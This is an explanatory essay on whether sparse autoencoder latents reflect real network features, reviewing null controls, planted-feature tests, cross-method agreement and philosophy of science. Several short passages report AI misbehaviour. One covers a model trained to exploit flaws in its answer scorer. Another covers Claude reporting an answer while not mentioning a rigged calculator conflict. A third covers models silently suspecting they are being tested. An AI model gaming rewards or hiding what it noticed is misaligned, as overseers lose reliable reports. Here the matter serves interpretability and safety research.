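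Sparse probing tests whether one or a few latents can identify a known concept, such as the topic of a news story. Researchers pick the latents that best separate examples of the concept from other text, then train a simple classifier on them. Causal editing tests whether changing latents alters one fact without altering related facts. For example, researchers might replace some of the latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", so that the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

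### Dictionaries with random parts

As controls for these measures, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with some parts held at or near random values. In one version, the decoder's directions stayed random and only the encoder learned. In another, the encoder's weights stayed random, so chance largely determined which text each latent fired on. In a third, each decoder direction could move, but only within about 37 degrees of its random starting point.

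The main comparison used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and BatchTopK, a variant of the top-k SAE that lets some activations use more latents than others. On three measures, at least one partly random version came close to the fully trained SAE. The partly random score was 0.87 against the trained SAE's 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing with one latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. Some of the partly random SAEs' latents had abstract labels, such as words expressing kindness.

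The version that came closest was not the same each time, however, as the full scores show.

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing, one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Random decoder directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Decoder directions kept near a random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random encoder weights | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No single random version matched the trained SAE throughout. Korznikov and colleagues also made 30 comparisons across two models and two SAE designs. The trained SAE did significantly better on explained variance in all 30, on probing in 21 and on editing in 20. Training clearly adds something, but less than a reader might infer from a score of 0.90 or 0.72 without a random version's score for comparison.

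Some of the close scores reflect the measure more than the quality of the SAEs. On Llama 3 8B, one partly random SAE explained none of the variance and did no better than guessing at probing, yet it scored 0.49 on causal editing, compared with 0.53 for the trained SAE. An edit that did nothing would score about 0.5, because it would preserve every other fact but never change the intended one. Both SAEs scored close to that, so the small gap between them doesn't show that the partly random one was any good.

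The probing comparison has a similar problem. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) repeated the standard tests on a single SAE for the same layer of Gemma 2 2B, changing only the test's random seed. For probing with one latent, a difference between two single scores was reliable only if it was at least about 0.035, and the gap between 0.69 and 0.72 is 0.03.

Random parts may do well partly because these dictionaries are so large. Among 73,728 latents, some will match almost any concept by chance, much as some spots in the salmon's brain matched the photographs. In causal editing, a training procedure selects which latents to swap, so it can assemble an edit from many directions that each mean little. The network is also fully trained, so even a random direction picks up some of the structure in its activations.

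### Lazy training

Korznikov and colleagues suggest that ordinary SAEs may work in a similar way. Under this hypothesis, which they call lazy training, an SAE reduces its error mainly by slightly adjusting its random starting directions, without finding new ones that match the network's features. In one SAE, explained variance reached 0.80 after 5% of training, compared with 0.86 at the end, while most decoder directions were still close to where they had started.

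The version with limited movement was meant to test this hypothesis. The chance that any of the 73,728 random starting points lies within 37 degrees of a feature in an arbitrary direction is below 1 in 10³¹⁵. A latent in this SAE therefore has almost no chance of pointing exactly along a given feature, yet the SAE scored nearly as well as a trained one.

But training can move a latent much closer to a feature without making it point exactly along it. If a direction starts at right angles to a feature and turns 37 degrees towards it, their similarity rises to 0.6. Two random directions in this space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Even when the researchers allowed a turn of only 18 degrees, a latent could reach 0.31. This version is better described as a restricted SAE than as a random one, so its good scores are weaker evidence against the measures than the other two versions'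 scores.

Lazy training also fits poorly with how often latents match across seeds. If two runs start a latent in unrelated directions and each turns it 37 degrees towards the same feature, the resulting latents have a similarity of only about 0.36. But 42% of the latents in Paulo and Belrose's SAEs matched across seeds at a similarity of 0.7 or more, so many of them must have moved much further. Paulo and Belrose trained their SAEs on 8 billion tokens, while Korznikov used 500 million, so lazy training may mostly describe the early part of a run.

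### Networks with random weights

Another control randomises the network instead of the SAE. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained top-k SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with several random versions, including the model before any training and one whose random weights had the same average and spread as the trained weights. They also fed a trained model fresh random numbers in place of each token's usual embedding, which removed any consistent link between the text and the activations.

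In the largest model, the interpretability scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise-fed control scored near chance. Reconstruction scores were also broadly similar for trained and random versions. In the smallest models, the random versions had noticeably lower interpretability scores. This may be why Bricken and colleagues' shuffled-weight control worked on their one-layer model.

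A random network can yield interpretable latents because it passes on structure from its input. If the input is a sum of a few directions, x = Dz, then multiplying it by any table of weights W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The sparse code z stays the same and only the directions change. An SAE could therefore recover a real pattern from a random network, but the pattern would come from the text. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random layers can make their input look sparser than it was. They left open which effect matters more in a full language model.

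The trained and random networks differed in what their latents responded to. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each latent's firing was spread over tokens. A latent that fires on only one token has an entropy of zero, while one that fires equally on eight has three bits. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as it should if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random versions, it was usually lower and did not rise in this way, since most latents fired on one or a few tokens.

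High entropy alone doesn't indicate abstraction, because the noise-fed control had high entropy too. Its latents fired on a wide range of tokens, but no label could predict which ones. Only the trained models had latents that fired on varied tokens in a way labels could predict. The usual interpretability score measures only how well a label predicts firing, so it rates a latent for the single word "span" as highly as one for errors in code.

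### What equal scores leave open

These controls don't show that the latents of trained models are unreal, just as the scan of the dead salmon didn't show that living brains are inactive. Two dictionaries can get equal scores because they are equally good or because the measure is too coarse to tell them apart. Heap and colleagues say they are not claiming that SAEs learn nothing extra from a trained network, and Korznikov and colleagues say their work is not "a verdict on SAEs as a paradigm".

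The controls undermine one common argument for realism, that latents must be the network's features because they have high average scores. They do less to weaken arguments based on specific latents. Suppressing the code-error latent makes the model ignore a bug, which is a much harder test to pass than having a predictable label. This evidence would be stronger if researchers had searched a random dictionary equally hard and found no latent with the same effect.

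### Planting the features

To test whether a measure rewards the right dictionary, researchers need data with known features. Korznikov and colleagues chose 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the features and built each artificial activation from about 20 of them. To match the data, they trained SAEs with 3,200 latents, about 20 of which could fire at a time. They counted a feature as recovered if some latent had a similarity of at least 0.8 with it.

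In the more realistic version of the test, some features appeared in about one activation in 16 and others in only one in 300,000. Three of the four SAE designs recovered 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them common, although the reconstructions explained about 71% of the variance. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 43%. In the simpler version, where all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%. BatchTopK and JumpReLU each recovered 3 of the 3,200 features but explained 67% of the variance.

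A sparse dictionary can therefore reconstruct activations well while finding almost none of the features. But TopK succeeded, so sparse dictionaries don't always fail this way, even with 32 times as many features as dimensions. If a network's activations were sums of sparse features, at least one existing design could find many of them under favourable conditions.

Those conditions include choosing a suitable k, the number of latents that may fire at once, and nobody knows the right value for a language model. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe another test, with 128 planted features, in which TopK's recovery fell from 98.4% at k = 20 to 23.4% at k = 50.

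Korznikov and colleagues go further and attribute TopK's advantage to the artificial set-up, because partly random TopK SAEs scored close to trained ones on Gemma 2 2B. This conclusion depends on the same measures that their controls had cast doubt on. If TopK had recovered many of Gemma's features, those measures might not have shown it.

Planted data can also test some of the measures. Chanin found that SAEs with better sparse probing scores generally recovered the planted features better, with rank correlations of 0.48 to 0.87 for concepts the dictionary could be expected to cover. But the scores bunched together at the top. On one task, almost all the trained SAEs were over 99% accurate, although their average similarity to the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Another benchmark measure, which tests whether removing latents can remove a bias, ranked a dictionary made from the true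 features below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. Automated interpretability and causal editing can't be checked this way, because they need real text or a real language model.

### How far planted data resemble a language model

Korznikov's 3,200 directions are crowded into 100 dimensions, where a random direction would typically have a similarity of about 0.36 with its closest neighbour. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, planted 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, where the figure is about 0.15. They estimate that a model the size of Gemma 2 2B would have similar overlap if it stored a billion features. If that is roughly right, the recovery rates of 7% to 9% may understate recovery in real models.

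Korznikov's data are probably too easy in other ways. Their features appear independently, while those in a language model presumably don't. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso added correlations and hierarchies, such as a "dog" feature that must be present whenever "golden retriever" is. They gave their SAEs only 4,096 latents, too few for all the features, because they assumed that real dictionaries are also too small. The best design had an average F1 score of about 0.88 at detecting the features its latents matched. Simple classifiers trained on the correct answers reached 0.97 for the most common features, so the activations contained information that the SAEs had failed to fully isolate.

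One SAE design in their tests, which picks its latents one after another, reconstructed the activations better as the features became more crowded, even though its latents matched the features less well. Explained variance would therefore have been a misleading basis for choosing that SAE.

The rankings also depend on training details. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn nested dictionaries of increasing size, matched the features best in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's tests. When Korznikov and colleagues ran four designs on the same benchmark with their own settings, Matryoshka did worst and TopK did best.

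Planted data can't settle the main dispute, because every activation in such data is a sum of features by construction. Tests on planted data show how well an SAE would do if the realist were right about the network. If a language model stores some things in curves, or has no fixed units for them, an SAE's success on planted data is no evidence that the latents it finds in the model are real.

### What a discriminating test would need

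A better test would use controls that match the claim. A randomised network can show whether a result depends on what the network learned, and a partly random SAE can show whether it depends on what the SAE learned. Researchers could add both controls to the test in which the Golden Gate latent fired on the same sentence in several languages. Latents in a random network mostly respond to particular tokens, so few should fire on every translation. A trained network may already process the translations alike, so even a random direction could respond to all of them. The result would count in the SAE's favour only if its latent did better than the best one from an equally large random dictionary, on sentences not used to choose either latent.

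The control should also go through every step of the analysis. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) does this in a study of whether models' explanations of their own answers reflect what influenced those answers. One control uses random directions with the same overall spread as real activations, to test whether any typical direction would have the same effect. The other shuffles the labels and repeats the whole fitting procedure, to test whether the procedure alone can produce the effect. Shuffling the labels was the stricter control, and the one that separated real effects from spurious ones.

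Neither kind of control tests whether a latent has the right boundaries. The direction halfway between "cat" and "car", for example, would beat a random direction on most measures. To test whether latents are units, researchers could replace pairs of latents with mixtures of the two and repeat the measurements. If the mixtures scored as well as the originals, the measures would give no reason to prefer the SAE's way of dividing the activations.

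*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls beating a null control a low bar, since several incompatible explanations may all beat it. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training the partly random versions alongside every new SAE design, with several seeds, and reporting the gap on each measure separately. In their own results for random decoder directions, the gap was 0.03 on one measure and 0.28 on another, which is more informative than saying the SAE passed or failed.

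## Whether independent methods agree

Besides running null controls, scientists check a finding by looking for it with a different method. If a scratch on a telescope's lens leaves a mark on every photograph, a second telescope won't show that mark. Many philosophers of science regard robustness, the agreement of methods that are unlikely to share an error, as one of the best reasons to believe in things nobody can see directly.

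### From Avogadro's number to the mesosome

In *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, Wimsatt (1981) described using several methods to "triangulate" on an object, much as surveyors fix a point by sighting it from different places. If three methods are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors are unrelated, all three will be wrong together in only 0.8% of cases. A standard example is Avogadro's number, the number of particles in a fixed amount of a substance. In the early 20th century, the physicist Jean Perrin cited thirteen independent ways of measuring it that gave much the same answer, which would have been very unlikely if atoms did not exist.

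Something is more robust the more independent ways scientists have to detect, measure, derive, produce or explain it. Wimsatt treated robustness as the criterion that separates real things from artifacts. Eronen, in *Robustness and Reality*, claims only that greater robustness gives scientists better grounds for thinking something real, because robustness comes in degrees and grows as science advances, whereas a thing's existence doesn't. *Robust Realism for the Life Sciences*, also by Eronen, gives the example of brain cells. One old method stains a few cells black so they show up under an ordinary microscope, while an electron microscope fires a beam through a thin slice of tissue. The two methods rely on different physical processes and theories, so a flaw in one would not affect the other.

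The mesosome is the standard warning that several methods can agree and still be wrong. It was supposed to be a pouch of membrane inside bacteria. Philip Fitz-James named it in 1960, after seeing it with several methods of preserving cells, under both light and electron microscopes and, he claimed, in living bacteria. For some 15 years, microscopists treated images of specimens prepared in various ways as evidence that it existed. Then more and more preparations failed to show it, and experiments showed that the chemicals used to preserve the cells damage membranes. Biologists concluded that the preparation had produced the mesosomes.

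Philosophers still disagree about what the mesosome case shows. Nicolas Rasmussen argued in 1993 that robustness had failed as a test, because many techniques had agreed on something false and microscopists had not used robustness to choose between conflicting observations. Culp (1994), in *Defending Robustness*, replied that the test had worked, since biologists accepted the mesosome while the evidence for it was more robust than the evidence against it, and dropped it when the balance shifted. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Biology* (2012) points out, nobody has a way to measure which of two conflicting bodies of evidence is more robust. Hudson (1999), in *Mesosomes*, doubts that robustness played any part. On his account, microscopists asked whether each preparation process was reliable, and rejected the mesosome when they learned what the chemicals did.

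Hudson's account best fits how the dispute ended, since an experiment on the chemicals, rather than a count of techniques, settled it. But the conflicting results also gave microscopists a reason to suspect the chemicals. Someone checking whether a latent is real can likewise look for methods that disagree, then test the step that might explain the disagreement.

### What independence requires

Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, blame the mesosome mistake on a shared step in preparing the samples. They call such misleading agreement pseudorobustness, and note that the conclusion it supports can still be true. In 1944, Oswald Avery and two colleagues reported six kinds of evidence that DNA was the substance that passed traits from one strain of bacteria to another. All six came from samples purified in the same way, and critics objected that a trace of protein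 in the samples might be responsible. Avery was right about DNA, but the critics were right that the six results could share an error.

Even when two methods use unrelated equipment, results that each support a conclusion can together count against it. Stegenga and Menon imagine a murder for which half the suspects come from La Jolla. The killer left a blond hair and some type A blood, and the tests on hair and blood have nothing in common. Of the La Jolla suspects, 60% are blond and 60% have type A blood, while both figures are 40% for the other suspects. Either clue alone therefore raises the chance that the killer is from La Jolla from 50% to 60%. But only 20% of the La Jolla suspects have both traits, compared with 40% of the others, so the two clues together lower the chance to 33%.

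What matters is a condition on probabilities. Let H be a hypothesis and E₁ and E₂ two results that each make H more likely. The results are independent in the relevant sense if

P(E₁ and E₂ | H) = P(E₁ | H) × P(E₂ | H)

and the same equation holds when H is false. In other words, once you know whether H is true, learning one result tells you nothing more about the other. If so, the two results together always support H more than either does alone.

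Suppose a researcher thinks a candidate feature has a 30% chance of being real, and each of two methods has an 80% chance of detecting a real feature and a 20% chance of detecting a spurious one. The table shows the chance that the feature is real after different results from the two methods.

| Results | Chance that the feature is real |
|---|---|
| One method detects it | 63% |
| Both detect it, with independent errors | 87% |
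| Both detect it, but a spurious result repeats with probability 0.7 | 66% |
| The first detects it and the second doesn't, with independent errors | 30% |

When the methods share errors, the second success raises the researcher's confidence that the feature is real by only three percentage points, because a spurious feature would probably have passed the second test too. A failure is also more informative when the method is independent, because it lowers that confidence back to 30%.

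Researchers rarely know these probabilities. Stegenga and Menon also warn that raising the probability of a hypothesis falls far short of justifying realism about it. And whether two results are independent depends on the hypothesis being tested. Two SAEs trained with different seeds are good independent checks on whether a latent came from the random initialization, but poor ones on whether the sparsity penalty determined its boundaries.

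### What interpretability methods share

Most of the current methods for finding features have something in common with an SAE, and so could share some of its errors.

| Method | What it shares with an SAE | How it differs |
|---|---|---|
| SAE with another seed | Activations, text, sparsity and design | Random start |
| Transcoder | Text, sparsity and a learned dictionary | Predicts a layer's output instead of rebuilding an activation |
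| Supervised probe | Activations, and often the human concept in the label | Learns from labelled examples, usually with no sparsity requirement |
| Neurons | Text that researchers use to label them | Come from the network's design, not from a trained dictionary |
| Natural language autoencoder | Activations, and the goal of rebuilding them | Describes an activation in sentences |
| Weight decomposition | Sparsity, and the text that shows which parts are in use | Splits up the weights |

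Latents that return under new seeds are like mesosomes seen in many samples prepared with the same chemical. The other comparisons are more informative.

### Transcoders and neurons

A transcoder for a single layer learns to predict the combined output of the layer's neurons without access to the individual neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 published transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models and found that many of their latents are still close copies of single neurons, reading from and writing to nearly the same directions. In the later layers, these latents were a minority of the dictionary but typically accounted for about half or more of all firing.

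The copies were also the most stable part of the dictionary. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, changing only the random seed. With about 32,000 latents, 9,800 had a close match in the other run, and 7,600 of those were copies of neurons. With a million latents, only 22,000 had a match, and about half of those were copies. The layer has 20,480 neurons if each neuron's positive and negative activations are counted separately, so even the million-latent dictionary had only about as many repeatable latents as the layer had neurons.

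A third measurement supports the same conclusion. The researchers compared how the real layer and a transcoder respond to small changes in their input. The transcoder scored about 0.3, where 1 is perfect agreement. Its neuron copies scored about the same by themselves, while the remaining latents scored only 0.05. In one of the two training set-ups, many of those remaining latents had stayed close to their random starting directions, as the lazy training hypothesis predicts. In the other, most of the latents that ever fired had moved far from theirs.

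The match between transcoder features and neurons is some of the best evidence that independent methods agree, because a transcoder starts from random directions and could have divided the layer in other ways. But the match can be explained without assuming that neurons are meaningful, since the layer's output is the sum of its neurons' outputs and copying neurons is therefore a good way to predict it. The result is stronger evidence that neurons are units of the layer's computation than that each one represents a single thing.

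The methods also disagree. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for 1,500 two-word phrases. For 76% of them, the passage that most strongly activated the best-matching latent contained the phrase, but for neurons the figure was close to zero. When Gemma translated the Russian word for "red", three neurons that also respond to other things were active, while the transcoder had latents specifically for red. The transcoder may have separated what the neurons had mixed, or it may have picked up patterns in the text that the model doesn't treat as units. The researchers are uncertain how far the model represents such features.

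### Probes

A supervised probe is a classifier that learns to recognise a chosen property, such as whether a statement is true, from activations that people have labelled. It has no dictionary and usually no sparsity requirement, so it avoids absorption and the other effects of an SAE's loss. Its weakness is that the researcher decides in advance what it should find. Training a probe for deception produces the direction that best separates the labelled examples, even if the network has no unit for deception.

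Probes can also succeed for the wrong reason. In the test with two-word phrases, classifiers based on neurons scored 0.988 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance) at telling text with a phrase from text without it. Yet hardly any of the chosen neurons responded most strongly to the phrase itself. If a latent and a probe both predict a label, they may only be using the same clue.

Matching directions would be stronger evidence, since an SAE receives no labels. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, looked for such matches to persona vectors, which are directions for named character traits that researchers find without a dictionary. They searched 131,072 latents for the nearest match to each of the vectors for sycophantic, evil and hallucinating behaviour in Llama 3.1 8B. The best similarities were 0.38, 0.35 and 0.26. Random directions would give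 a best similarity of about 0.07, so the matches were not due to chance, but they are far below the usual 0.7 threshold in seed studies.

The dictionary still held much of the information. It covered two models, so each shared latent had one direction in Llama and another in Qwen3-8B. Jiralerspong and Bricken took the latents closest to the sycophancy vector, averaged their Qwen directions, and steered Qwen with the average. Qwen became sycophantic in much the same way as Llama. The two methods' results therefore agree that something in this region of the activations matters for sycophancy, but not that a single latent represents it. A safety team that monitored only the closest latent would be relying on a direction about 68 degrees from the sycophancy vector.

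### Describing activations in sentences

Natural language autoencoders abandon the list of directions altogether. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build one from two copies of the model they want to study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation in the place where it would normally receive a word's embedding, and writes a description of a few short paragraphs. The second, the reconstructor, contains only the layers up to the one that produced the activation. It reads the description and tries to rebuild the activation. If h is the activation and z the description, training reduces

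‖h − AR(z)‖²

where AR(z) is the reconstructor's output. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, in which it earns a higher reward when the reconstruction is closer.

This objective doesn't require z to be readable or true. The researchers first train the verbalizer on Claude's summaries of the text leading up to each activation, so that it starts out writing ordinary English. During the main training, a penalty discourages it from drifting far from that style. The explained variance rises from 0.3 to 0.4 after the first stage to 0.6 to 0.8 at the end.

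This design avoids the SAE's sparsity penalty and fixed dictionary, so agreement between the two methods would be useful evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report strong agreement between the descriptions and SAE latents, but say the agreement is hard to measure because the descriptions are often more specific. In one test, they gave Claude Opus 4.6 a calculator rigged to return 492 when the answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand, and an attribution graph showed latents for "ends with 91" firing before the calculator returned its result.

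The methods are less independent than they look, however. Both learn to reconstruct activations, and both rely on language models for words, either to label the latents or to write the descriptions. The verbalizer is also a capable language model, so it can guess. For a rhyming couplet whose first line mentions a carrot and ends in "grab it", the descriptions indicated that Claude was planning to end the next line with "rabbit". An earlier study had used latents to find the same plan in a different Claude model. But the verbalizer could have guessed "rabbit" from the carrot and the rhyme alone. When the researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description and steered Claude with the difference between the two reconstructions, the rhyme changed about half the time, which is some evidence that the description reflected Claude's plan and was not just a guess.

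Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that accurately reconstructing an activation from a description shows only that the description contains enough information to pick out that activation. A librarian can likewise use a shelf number to fetch the right book without learning what it is about. They apply this argument to one of the method's main uses, detecting when a model suspects a test without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions of such suspicion became less common when they made test prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld reply that the same thing would happen if the activation merely recorded that a prompt looked artificial, so the change doesn't establish that the model believes it is being tested.

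A description can also identify an activation by quoting the text, without explaining the activation. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested a version of the autoencoder that receives activations from 12 neighbouring tokens. Its descriptions copied an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the original text, compared with 2.8 for the usual version. A reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of text, with no description, reached an explained variance of 0.64, not far below the full system's 0.8. The paper's assessment is that this isn't a serious problem at present, because the descriptions still did well on other tests. But a high reconstruction score may depend much more on the text than on anything the model has worked out from it.

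The clearest disagreement between natural language autoencoders and SAEs came from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers. AI agents using a natural language autoencoder could identify this as the cause of the model's odd behaviour, but SAEs did not reliably help. The SAEs had latents for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. This could mean that the SAEs missed a real feature. However, the verbalizer began as a copy of the misaligned model, so its explanations may have drawn on information about the flaws in its own weights rather than in the activation. Starting the verbalizer from a version of the model without that training would help to distinguish between these explanations.

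### Splitting the weights

A description of activations may only reflect the text, so a method that starts from the weights would help. Weight decomposition divides a network's weights into simple parts, so that only a few are needed for any given input. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) compared one such method, VPD, with transcoders by replacing all four MLP layers of a small language model at once. For the same number of active parts, VPD did less damage to the model's predictions. The paper concedes that the comparison is somewhat unfair, since VPD is trained on the performance of the whole model while transcoders are usually trained one layer at a time. The comparison also measures only accuracy, and two methods can be equally accurate without finding the same units.

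Agreement between them would also be weaker evidence than the difference in starting point suggests. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) shows that a transcoder can be rewritten as a form of weight decomposition. A transcoder latent reads the input x along one direction, v, and writes along another, u, so when it fires it adds

u(v · x)

to the output, leaving aside the fixed offsets. A simple piece of a weight table does exactly the same thing. Both methods look for a small number of such pieces, and so both might prefer "red circle" to "red" plus "circle" if the text made that cheaper.

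The best-supported case of agreement across methods is still the variable for the state in the Dallas example. Attribution graphs and lenses both found it, in models from different companies. Unlike attribution graphs, a lens doesn't use a sparse dictionary, so a mistake caused by sparsity should not have appeared in both. The methods agree that the model works out the state before the capital, but not on a particular latent, because each marks out the state in its own way.

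### The same feature in different models

If separately trained models contain the same features, no single training run can be responsible for them. But "the same" is hard to define, because two models may have activations of different lengths, and their directions have no common coordinates. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) lists five ways parts of two models can correspond. They may do the same job, appear at the same stage of training, sit in similar positions, have similar connections, or occupy similar regions of the weights or activations. Trott studied attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between tokens, in four sizes of Pythia. Heads that attend to the previous token appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps whatever the seed, but their positions varied much more.

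Researchers mostly treat two latents as matching if they fire on the same text. When they train a separate SAE for each model and then compare the latents, only a minority have a match. This is weak evidence that the models differ, because even SAEs trained on the same model learn different sets of latents.

A crosscoder avoids the matching problem by learning one dictionary for several models together. Each latent has its own direction in each model, and the same code is used to rebuild all the models' activations. This favours agreement. Jiralerspong and Bricken explain that an ordinary crosscoder tends to find shared latents because a latent reduces the error more if it helps to rebuild both models' activations. In their artificial data, it consistently learned concepts found in only one model later than shared ones. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that the standard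 sparsity penalty can have the opposite effect, making a shared feature look as though it belongs to one model.

In a universal SAE, one randomly chosen model produces the code for each batch of data, and every model has to rebuild its own activations from that code. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) applies a related design to four language models with about a billion parameters each. During training, the models sometimes jointly determine which latents fire, and sometimes one model determines this for all of them. The shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much variance as separate SAEs.

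Their results also show how easily a tool can create agreement. When the models choose latents together, the latents fire together by construction, and in that test an older method called SPARC seemed to align them best. When each model chose alone, SPARC fell behind SharedSAE, whose latents had correlations between models 1.8 times as high as those of separate SAEs matched afterwards. The second test is fairer, but SharedSAE's loss still rewards it for rebuilding one model's activations from another's code. The result therefore shows that one dictionary can serve four models with little drawback, but not that each model, studied alone, would divide its activations that way.

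*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) instead translated each model's activations into a common space and trained a single SAE there. For 590 latents, it compared the inputs that most activated each latent in different models. The median overlap was 0.569, which for two lists of 100 inputs would mean about 73 in common. That is substantial, but more than a quarter of such a latent's top inputs in one model would still be missing from the other model's list.

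### Are models converging?

According to the Platonic representation hypothesis, as models become more capable, their representations converge on a common statistical model of the world, even if they learn from different data or from images instead of text. If so, there is reason to expect different networks to share features, and those features might reflect the structure of the world as much as that of any one network.

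The evidence for convergence has weakened. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that making networks deeper or wider can by itself raise their similarity scores. They corrected for this by comparing each score with those obtained after shuffling the data, so that activations from the two models no longer corresponded. Most of the apparent convergence in overall structure vanished, but the models still tended to have the same items as neighbours. If one model places a picture of a dog close to pictures of wolves, another tends to do so too, though not at the same distances. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports that a model's ability is linked to its similarity to other models only when similarity is measured by shared neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) also separates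 relations between items from the distances between them.

Agreement between models about which concepts are similar is weak evidence for particular features. Two models can both place dogs near wolves even if one has a direction for dogs and the other has only directions for fur, size and shape.

Some similarity between models doesn't depend on learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that language models with random weights were more similar to one another than trained models were. The paper attributes the similarity that remains after training to shared architecture and the shared statistics of language. Models also don't always solve a task in the same way. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) developed a score for whether two models use the same procedure, which doesn't require knowing what the procedure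 is. When the task was to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", the average score was 0.73 within the Pythia family and 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, but only 0.13 between the two families. The Pythia models have the same training data and similar designs, so their agreement is not surprising.

Shared training data weakens some conclusions but not others. Suppose two models both have a variable for the year because both learned from text full of dates. The variable is still in both models, even though the shared data explains why. Their agreement would be poor evidence that every intelligent system needs such a variable. It would also be poor evidence about either model if the SAE had found the pattern in the text being processed rather than in anything the models had learned.

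Differences between models can help rule out that last possibility. Jiralerspong and Bricken ran Llama and Qwen on the same text and reserved part of the dictionary for each model. One of Qwen's latents was for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and steering with it changed how much Qwen censored its answers. One of Llama's was for American exceptionalism. The text alone can't explain why a latent works in one model and not in the other.

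Reserving latents forces some of them to look exclusive to one model, and in artificial data this produced more false positives. The researchers therefore trained a separate linear map between the two models, used it to translate each latent's direction into the other model, and steered both models. For many of the reserved latents, the translated direction did not reproduce the effect the latent had in its own model. The test covered only latents that were already easy to interpret and had clear effects when steered, so it doesn't show how many of the others mark a real difference between the models.

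## Whether changing a feature shows that the network uses it

Jiralerspong and Bricken steered Llama and Qwen to check whether some latents marked real differences between the two models. Like many arguments that features are real, this test assumes that something must be real if researchers can change it and get a predictable effect. The philosopher Ian Hacking gave the best-known defence of this idea in *Representing and Intervening* (1983).

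### Spraying electrons

Hacking traced his realism to a friend's account of a search for free quarks, which would have shown up as a third of an electron's charge on a tiny ball of niobium. To adjust the ball's charge, the physicists sprayed it with electrons or positrons. "So far as I'm concerned," Hacking wrote, "if you can spray them, they are real." He was impressed that the physicists were using electrons to investigate something else, rather than testing whether electrons exist. Hacking thought a theorist might stay agnostic about electrons, as van Fraassen recommended, but an experimenter who relies on them could not. He called this view entity realism because it requires belief in electrons but not in any particular theory of them.

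Critics doubt that someone can believe in an entity without also believing some theory about it. Drayson (2025) reports in *Representations are (still) theoretical posits* that one critic compared Hacking's position to believing in hobgoblins without any beliefs about what hobgoblins are like or do. Some defenders reply that experiments can detect certain properties of an entity, such as an electron's charge, while its other properties depend on a theoretical model. Another objection is that the test is too permissive. Engineers manipulate the "holes" in a semiconductor, for example, but a hole is only a place where an electron is missing.

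People can also use a thing successfully while misdescribing it. *Five Theses on Instrumental Realism* imagines that computer diskettes store information radioactively and that IBM, fearing for its sales, told everyone they were magnetic. People save and retrieve files with hardly any problems, which gives them every reason to believe in diskettes but is no evidence that diskettes are magnetic. Similarly, a researcher who steers a network with a latent may be right about the direction but wrong about its label.

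### From electrons to representations

*Entity Realism About Mental Representations* (Nanay 2019) applies Hacking's test to the mind. It sets two conditions for believing in a representation: changes in it must directly affect behaviour, and the effect must have no straightforward explanation without representations. Sunflower buds fail the second condition because a simple response to light explains how they follow the sun.

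One of Nanay's examples comes from a study of British matchboxes. A Swan Vestas box is 25% larger than a Scottish Bluebell box. When people reached for a Scottish Bluebell box enlarged to Swan Vestas size, they opened their hands less widely than for a real Swan Vestas box. Their grip therefore depended on what they remembered about the brand as well as the size they saw. Nanay concludes that the representations guiding such movements are real, but warns against extending the conclusion to beliefs and desires.

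Drayson objects that the experimenters changed the matchbox and only inferred that a representation had changed. In more direct experiments, neuroscientists electrically stimulated monkeys' neurons that respond to motion in one direction, and the monkeys moved their eyes in that direction more often. Drayson accepts that this might justify believing that the neurons have some property, but argues that justifying a claim about what they represent requires a theory of how neural states get their content.

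Researchers can set a network's activations to any value, so the complaint about matchboxes doesn't apply to steering. But the problem of content remains, because an effect on the output doesn't by itself show what a direction stands for.

Much steering also falls short of Hacking's standard, because it shows that a latent has an effect but doesn't use the latent to investigate anything else. The *MicroLens* version of the Dallas experiment came closer by using swaps to find out which copy of the state the later layers read.

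### Ten times the maximum

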